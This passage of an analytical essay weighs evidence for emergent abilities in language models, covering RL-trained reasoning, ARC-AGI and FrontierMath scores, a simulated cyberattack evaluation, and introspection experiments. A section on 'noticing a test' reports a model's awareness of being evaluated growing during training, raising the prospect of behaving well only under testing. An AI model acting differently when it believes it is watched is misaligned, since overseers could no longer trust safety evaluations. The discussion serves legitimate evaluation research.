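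Some of these tests would take months to run, and a researcher at METR said in the same discussion that the university test would be much harder to build than any existing benchmark. They are also the tests on which a new kind of ability would be easiest to recognize. If researchers mostly test what is easy to grade, published results could show fewer new abilities because few easily graded tests are left, whether or not new abilities have become rarer in the models.

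## Long written reasoning as a test case

The strongest candidate for an ability that appeared after GPT-3.5 comes from competition mathematics, which is easy to grade. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, in which they try an approach, find a mistake, and go back to try another. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example, but OpenAI didn't publish its training method. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best case to examine because its developer, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

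### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first training it on worked solutions. Each training step had five parts:

1. The training program picked 32 questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a definite result or programming problems with test cases.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The prompt told it only to put its reasoning first and its final answer second, each between tags.
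3. Every answer earned a reward for being correct and another for using the tags. The content of the reasoning had no effect on the reward.
4. The program compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
5. It then adjusted the model's parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average answers more probable and those in worse-than-average answers less probable.

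The comparison in the fourth part uses the formula

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

where *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, and *Aᵢ* determines how strongly the program reinforces or discourages it. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for tags. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If none are correct, every *Aᵢ* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

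That limits what this method can teach. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has about an 8% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which is enough for training to build on over time. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never get a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied this kind of training to a range of open base models, found that it fails when the problems are too hard for the base model to explore.

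### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, using about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a 30-question American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, the score was 86.7%. Both scores were well above the average for human competitors.

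The answers also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. At one point in training, the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reviewing its work. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment", a phrase the model wrote when it stopped in the middle of solving an equation with nested square roots and started again from the original equation.

The score and the length of the answers both jumped after about 8,200 steps. DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum answer length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and attributes both jumps to that change.

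The improvement was very large, but it didn't start from chance. Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would score about 0.1%. The model already scored 15.6% before it had learned much from the rewards.

### One attempt or 256

The scores of 15.6% and 77.9% are averages over single attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked what happens when the untrained model gets many attempts. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, independently, then

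pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose reinforcement learning raises *p* from 0.5% to 60%.

| Attempts (*k*) | Chance of a solution before training | Chance of a solution after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 16 | 7.7% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The same 120-fold increase in the success rate can look like emergence or not, depending on how many attempts the model gets. When it gets one attempt, training seems to have given it a new ability. But even before this training, the model usually finds a solution within 256 attempts, so training seems only to have brought out an ability it already had.

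Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 difficult problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems.

| Training steps | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts |
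|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5% | 96.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 74.4% | 97.2% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 75.4% | 96.0% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 76.3% | 95.4% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on a single attempt more than doubled on both tests, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts barely changed and then fell. Given many attempts at the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a similar base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model much more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

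Their results are less one-sided than their summary claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones on every benchmark. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models still scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model did not. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't support "consistently". The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not among them. The run in the table also used fewer than a tenth as many answers as DeepSeek's run.

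Still, newer models show the same pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 19.8% with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%.

Treating success at a large *k* as proof that an ability was already present has two problems. First, a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer by chance. Picking numbers from 0 to 999 at random would give a 23% chance of hitting the answer to an AIME question in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Second, reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model finds. Any problem it learns from directly must have been solvable with enough attempts at that stage of training, so a test on such problems will tend to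 favour elicitation as the explanation. Better evidence would come from testing whether the trained model can use what it learned on easier problems to solve harder ones that the base model practically never solves.

### Right answers from faulty working

A model can reach a correct final answer through unsound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@*k* therefore overstates the reasoning ability of base models. They propose a stricter measure that counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

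They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used another language model to check their reasoning. On ordinary pass@*k*, the base model caught up as usual. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every *k* up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data was collected, so the base model can't have memorized its problems. The difference was much less apparent on two easier tests, and training did not improve results on a test with many physics problems.

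Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct final answers could improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, and the rest use faulty reasoning, which does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Training reinforces sound attempts because they average 0.9, and discourages faulty ones because they average 0.1, even though nobody checks the reasoning. This depends on sound reasoning succeeding more often than faulty reasoning, which they admit may not always hold. In their own training run, many correct answers to easy questions still contained faulty reasoning after 180 steps.

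Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some answers by hand. They looked at the hardest AIME 2024 problems that each model solved, after removing easily guessed ones. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. On the hardest school-level problems in GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model.

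One of the solutions printed as correct shows how difficult such checks are. The problem gives the numbers of residents of a town who own various things, and asks how many own all four. The base model first gets a negative number of residents, recognizes that this is impossible and starts again. Its second attempt leads to a contradiction, and its third gives the correct answer, 73, but only because two addition errors cancel out. The model adds the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. The solution is good evidence that a base model can notice an error and go back without any reinforcement learning, but it does little to show that the model reasons reliably.

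The stricter measure also has weaknesses. The judge was a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it might be biased toward the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of its decisions by hand, but these checks reduce random errors more than they reduce a consistent bias. A lead that lasts to 1,024 attempts could also disappear with more. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning makes sound reasoning more common, but they don't show that the base model was incapable of it.

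### Longer training

Most of the experiments that found no new abilities were short and covered one subject. Wen and colleagues describe ProRL, a study by Liu and colleagues, which suggested that such training may stop before the model has begun to explore. ProRL trained for much longer and reported new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss on pass@*k*. Wen and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found significant improvements at up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on a programming test. The programming result is harder to dismiss because a program rarely passes all its tests by luck.

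NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar long run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on about 136,000 mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following tasks. The training penalizes the model for straying too far from an earlier version, called the reference model. The researchers periodically replaced the reference model, which let the model keep improving after its progress had stalled. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. However, these are single-attempt scores, and the researchers trained the model on the same kinds of puzzle as the test. The starting model had also learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's answers before this training began. The gains show that long training can be very effective, but not that it can create long reasoning in a model without any.

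Some of the loss at large *k* comes from the training method. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a different penalty, which discourages the model from losing solutions it could already produce, improves both single-attempt accuracy and pass@*k*. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of solutions a model can produce, though preserving that range doesn't show that the model has found new ones.

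The 2026 papers mostly support a middle position. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. In another experiment, training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with lenient marking of the answer format. The paper describes this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. Accuracy alone can't show whether any of the newly solved problems had been beyond the model's ability before.

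*Select and Improve* (2026) has more control over what the model knew beforehand. It first trained models on worked solutions that reasoned only forwards from the given facts, only backwards from the goal, or in either direction. Reinforcement learning then helped the one-directional models with longer problems than those in the worked solutions, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% and 50%. They made essentially no progress on problems that suited the other direction, so in this experiment reinforcement learning extended the strategy they already had but did not teach them the missing one. The models that knew both strategies did well because reinforcement learning taught them which to use.

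Researchers had not settled the dispute by late 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the problems come in a suitable order. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes reasoning behaviours as arising spontaneously during reinforcement learning. Zhang and Lu's group calls it an open question whether training teaches new abilities or brings out old ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from small open models, since outsiders can't compare a closed frontier model with its base model.

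### Backtracking before reinforcement learning

Some of the behaviour that DeepSeek found surprising in DeepSeek-R1-Zero was already present in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model on 500 mathematics questions and found "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in a fair number of its answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate. A sudden increase in the word "wait" is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

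Zhang and colleagues tested which changes do matter. They let their base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first choice for the next token whenever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

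The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's choices at particular points, whereas the fixed rule added the word at the wrong points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes the base model's already probable answers more probable. A sampling method that does this without training recovered between 18% and 27% of the improvement on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. So training has other effects too. The 4% of tokens that change may be where the difficult decisions are.

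### Did step-by-step prompting already show it?

The same disagreement came up in the comments under *A Bear Case*. Ruthenis regarded the quick success of step-by-step prompting as an early sign of long reasoning. Another commenter replied that prompting had never really brought out long reasoning. In this commenter's view, the important part is an efficient search within a single answer, sometimes lasting 100,000 tokens, in which the model learns from each failed possibility and spends less effort on similar ones. The commenter cited the s1 paper as evidence that a prompted model can't do this, even if someone keeps adding "Wait" to the end of its working.

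In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on just 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. It beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. They also used a method they call budget forcing to control how long the model reasoned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes its two parts. If the reasoning gets too long, the program ends it and makes the model answer. If the model tries to stop too early, the program removes the end marker and adds "Wait", so the model carries on. With budget forcing, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, which is two more of the 30 problems.

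Later work casts doubt on the second part. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from cutting answers short, which lowers the scores for short answers. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, and the score rose the fourth time but fell the fifth. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that a model trained with a fixed length limit used more tokens after "Wait" without the usual improvement from longer reasoning.

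The commenter was right that a prompt or an extra word doesn't produce the full ability. But 1,000 examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch, so their large effect supports Ruthenis. The examples may still have taught the model something about how to search, since the worked solutions came from stronger reasoning models. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers, unlike one trained by reinforcement learning, beat its base model at every number of attempts. The commenter also expected a little fine-tuning to bring out an ability at a smaller scale than prompting could, as Snell and colleagues had found for ordinary benchmarks. If so, whether a model counts as having long reasoning depends on how much help the testers allow.

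### The four properties of emergence

Solving hard problems reliably and going back to correct mistakes are different abilities, and they differ on the four properties. Here, "earlier" means the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Property | Solving hard problems reliably | Going back to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier model lacked it | Yes on one attempt, but often not on hundreds | No, it did so occasionally |
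| Its onset was sharp | A large rise over thousands of steps, with one jump when DeepSeek raised the length limit | A sudden increase in "wait" during training |
| Nobody predicted it | DeepSeek was aiming for it but published no numerical forecast | DeepSeek expected new forms of reasoning but not this one in particular |
| Developers did not train for it | No, they rewarded correct answers | Yes, the reward ignored the working |

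Emergence requires both absence and unpredictability, and neither ability clearly has both. DeepSeek skipped the usual training on worked solutions because it expected unrestricted reinforcement learning to be better at producing new kinds of reasoning, and o1 had recently shown that something similar was possible. That expectation was too general to predict a score of 77.9% on AIME. But nobody seems to have tried to forecast the score, so the result can't count as a failed prediction.

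It isn't clear whether the ability depends on scale. According to Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek reported that its method did not work well on a 32-billion-parameter model. Another group then used a better training recipe to get a model of the same size above 50% on AIME, and Wen and colleagues reached about 44% when they repeated it. DeepSeek's poor result was therefore at least partly due to its method rather than the model's size.

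The comparison in the table also doesn't directly test the claim about GPT-3.5, because the base models in these studies came out in 2024 and 2025. If they could already reason at length before reinforcement learning, either GPT-3.5 could too or models gained the ability in pre-training after GPT-3.5. In the second case, the ability would be new since GPT-3.5 even if Yue and colleagues are right about everything. It could also have appeared simply because developers had started to put more instruction and reasoning data into pre-training.

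None of these studies tested GPT-3.5. OpenAI has the model and could test it directly by fine-tuning it on the 1,000 s1 examples, giving it several hundred attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, and having someone check the working. If it solved most of the problems that later base models solve, long reasoning would be a case of elicitation. If it solved hardly any, the ability would be new since GPT-3.5, but the test wouldn't show that it was unpredictable.

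## Sudden gains on hard tests and abilities reported as untrained

If the best models of early 2026 scored close to zero on a test, GPT-3.5 would almost certainly have done no better, so there is no need to test it separately. Scores on several hard tests have since risen from almost nothing to near the maximum, and researchers have also reported a few abilities that no developer seems to have set out to train. It is difficult to work out what raised the test scores and whether anyone could have predicted the rise, and it is often unclear whether earlier models lacked the untrained abilities.

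### Grid puzzles and targeted training

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the second version, describes puzzles that require only elementary knowledge and are all unique, so that nobody can memorize them. People need about five minutes for a typical one.

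The best models scored 3.0% in May 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026. An answer counts only if every cell of the grid is correct, which probably made the rise look steeper. ARC Prize is more concerned about training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third version of the test, explains how a developer can get around the protection against memorizing. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, leaving few in the real test that are unfamiliar to the model.

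ARC Prize believes this has happened with frontier models, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in one line of its reasoning, correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they raised the model's score.

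ARC Prize's 2025 competition gives a better idea of what targeted training can do. A team from NVIDIA won with 24%, eight times what the best general-purpose models had scored in May, using artificial puzzles, extra training during the test and a model with only 4 billion parameters. To find out how much of the 84.6% comes from targeted training, researchers would have to give a frontier model from early 2025 the same preparation, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with older models on MMLU.

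*ARC-AGI-3* also reports that in March 2026 even the newest base models still did poorly on the first version of the test, while reasoning models did well. If so, pre-training alone did not produce the ability. As with competition mathematics, it is unsettled whether reinforcement learning created the ability or brought it out.

### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and guess the goal by trying things, then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them completed. It published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 harder ones private, half of them for testing commercial models.

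The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each completed level, it is roughly

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person took and *a* is the number the model took. Later levels count for more, with the fifth level worth five times as much as the first.

| Result in a game with five levels | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Completes only the first level, as efficiently as a typical person | 6.7% |
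| Completes all five levels with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Completes the first three levels as efficiently as a typical person | 40% |
| Completes all five levels as efficiently as a typical person | 100% |

When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A model could get that score just by completing the first level efficiently in about four of the 55 games. Squaring the ratio makes late improvement look steep, and ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person. The score of a slow but steadily improving model could therefore stay near zero and then rise suddenly.

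That is probably not the main explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works. The score then mostly reflects how many levels a model understands.

The harness has a much larger effect. A harness is the program that shows the model the state of the game, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using other games. In another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. To score 97.1%, the model had to read the grid and choose valid actions, but the harness supplied some of the strategy. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

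OpenAI found that simpler changes also help. The official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarized long records. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's tests would have scored 48%.

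ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves private reasoning and summarizes long records.

| OpenAI model | Standard harness, private games | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
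| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (private games) |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this error and admits that the site had made it too. The gain is still very large when both models use the same harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol. With preserved reasoning, the gap was probably at least 60 points, since Sol's 38.3% comes from the easier public games.

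The gain looks less abrupt when other companies' models fill in the gaps between releases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's page on that model. OpenAI's own scores also look more regular as odds (points scored divided by points missed). The odds doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, rose 21-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and rose 20-fold from Sol to Astra. Predicting another 21-fold rise after Sol would have given 64% for Astra, almost exactly its actual score.

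The same method would have predicted only 0.8% for Sol, so by this measure the unexpected gain came one model earlier. But this calculation was made in hindsight, and someone who picks a formula after seeing the results can usually find one that fits. The releases also differ in more than scale, and scores of 0.2% and 0.4% are too low to establish a trend.

ARC Prize wrongly expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this a "step-function change", but it published no numerical forecast and described its expectation only after the results had contradicted it.

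The result also bears on the claim that models have gained no new kind of ability. Before the test came out, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said that the test would require new abilities, including exploration, memory and working out one's own goals. Astra can learn an unfamiliar game and finish it, at least when the rules are fixed and the game has a definite end, whereas the game-playing agents that Ruthenis had cited as evidence of poor agency got stuck in loops.

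Targeted training could still explain part of the gain. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so memorized solutions wouldn't help much, but practice on thousands of similar games might. ARC Prize tries to keep systems prepared specially for its test off the official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect OpenAI's training data.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved two or three of the original 50 problems, or about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the one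 problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different sets because many of the original problems contained mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the correction fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had wrong answers on file, so that correct solutions to them were marked wrong, a model that scored 5% on the full set would have solved just under 9% of the sound problems. The correction therefore explains very little of the rise. The errors could have created a false plateau, though, since a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old set.

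Training is harder to rule out. Epoch AI has disclosed that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so results on problems the company has never seen would be the most informative. Developers have also trained reasoning models heavily on mathematics with checkable answers, which makes success on such problems less surprising.

A rise from 5% to 97.6% also doesn't establish a jump, because developers released many models in those 14 months. To judge whether the rise was predictable, forecasters would need to fit a curve to the weaker models and check it against the later ones, as Ruan and colleagues did for older tasks. Without such a test, the FrontierMath scores show that models can now do something GPT-3.5 could not, but they don't show that the improvement was emergent.

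### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how far they get through a 32-step cyberattack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

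| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given in the text | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given in the text | 6 of 10 |

Models went from completing half of the attack's steps to completing about two thirds, while the share of attempts that finished the whole attack rose from zero to 30%. Under the stricter measure, an attempt that fails at the last step counts as a complete failure, just as an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit does.

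The average number of steps makes progress look smoother than it probably was. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in ten attempts, and 96 of those came from its three successful attempts. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6. So Mythos Preview usually stopped about where the older model did, but sometimes finished. That looks more like getting past an obstacle than getting slightly better at every step, though AISI would have to compare individual attempts to confirm it.

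Luck could explain the difference between zero and three successes. If both models had the same chance of finishing, Mythos Preview would still get all three successes about one time in ten. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the newer version's six successes, because the same calculation gives that result a probability of about one in 200.

Where the jump appears also depends on how many tokens a model can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and models were still making progress as they approached that limit, so Opus 4.6 might have finished with a higher one. The network had no active defenders, and models faced no consequences for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that models can complete a long attack on a weakly protected network, but not that they could break into a well-defended one.

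AISI could also compare the new models with an earlier trend, which is rare in the debate about emergence. On a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, it estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, much as METR does for software. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend.

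This is among the better evidence that recent models have done something their predecessors' results did not predict. But AISI did not offer its curve as a forecast, and the rapid revision from 8 to 4.7 months suggests that anyone using it as one should have expected large errors. The trend is also over time, not scale. Nobody knows by how much the models exceeded it, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

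Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. In the company's internal tests, Opus 4.6 almost never developed a working exploit on its own.

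Outsiders can't check this account, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out a lot of relevant training. Anthropic deliberately made the model better at programming, and someone who understands a program well enough to repair its flaws knows much of what an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements help with both repairing flaws and exploiting them. Some progress at attacks was therefore predictable, but the size of the increase seems to have been a surprise.

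### Noticing a test

Developers have reason not to train a model to recognize safety tests, because it might then behave well only during them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported that this ability had grown anyway during one of OpenAI's training runs. The share of test cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

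The result is worrying for anyone who relies on such tests, but it's weak evidence of emergence. The model already showed some awareness at the start, and two percentages aren't enough to tell whether the change was sudden. The change also happened during the training of one model, so it is little evidence about the effects of scale. Reinforcement learning consists largely of scored artificial exercises, so a model that learns to recognize the features of an exercise may be getting better at what its training rewards, even if nobody wrote a reward for recognizing them.

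Researchers also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use. A rate of 20.6% in tests would be good evidence that the model can tell tests from real conversations if it almost never suspects a test in real ones. If it suspects a test in 20% of real conversations, the same rate would show only that it is often suspicious.

Researchers who look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning can find only what the model writes down. GPT-3.5 did not normally write long reasoning before its answers, so a lack of remarks about being tested would not show that it couldn't recognize a test. Asking it directly to sort real conversations from test cases would be fairer, but the result would not be comparable with the 2% and 20.6% figures.

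### Reporting injected concepts

Another reported ability is limited introspection, in which a model accurately describes something about its own internal state. A model's description of its thoughts is poor evidence of introspection, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the internal states of several Claude models and checked whether their descriptions changed too. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, first published the research in 2025.

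The main experiment had four steps:

1. Lindsey asked the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. He subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern specific to that word.
2. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it noticed one.
3. In some trials, he added the recorded pattern to the activations while the model answered. In others, he changed nothing.
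4. Another model graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey chose the injection strength and network layer that worked best, so the 20% may be slightly too high. With 50 concepts, its standard error is about six percentage points. But a model guessing words at random would almost never name the right one, so luck can't explain the result.

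Lindsey also tested less interesting explanations. To check whether an injected pattern just makes the model more likely to answer yes, he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. He also considered whether the pattern makes the model more likely to talk about dust, with claiming to notice a thought giving it a way to do so. When a new prompt let the model discuss any concept if it had noticed nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of trials.

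The ability depends heavily on how the model is prompted. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. He stresses that the rest of what a model says about an injected thought, such as how it feels, may be invented.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and reached a narrower interpretation. Those models could often detect that something was wrong but not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. Lindsey had seen a hint of this in one version of Claude Opus 4, which reported thoughts without any injection and most often named apples and elephants. Lederman and Mahowald's result doesn't refute the 20%, since those trials required the right concept, but it suggests that detecting a disturbance and identifying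 it are separate abilities.

It is doubtful that either ability emerged with scale. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the other models, performance was not strongly related to general ability. Some older models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, so their usual training may have hidden the ability. None of the base models had more correct detections than false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, conclude in a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that post-training largely brings out introspection.

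Lindsey told Transformer that the ability "emerged without training" (*Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*). This fits the finding about post-training if he meant that nobody trained the models to detect injections. The general training that turns a base model into an assistant still seems to be necessary.

Nobody can yet say whether the ability is newer than GPT-3.5. The experiment requires access to a model's activations, which OpenAI has not given outsiders for GPT-3.5, and the oldest models Lindsey tested were from the Claude 3 family of 2024. Since nobody had run this experiment on earlier models, it may have revealed an old ability, just as players of AI Dungeon discovered one that GPT-3 already had. Lederman and Mahowald's results with open models suggest that a better test would be to repeat the experiment on a series of models with the same post-training.

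### Mathematics without written working

Researchers did test GPT-3.5 for one small ability, which is to benefit from extra text that contains no new information. When a model has to answer a mathematics problem without written working, it can compute only while it processes the prompt and produces the answer. Each additional token lets the network do more computation, so even meaningless filler might help.

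*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* describes experiments at Redwood Research that found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 from writing filler such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites this and a similar negative result, but warns that they can't show whether filler would also fail at larger scales, because the early models' failure might not come from a built-in limit.

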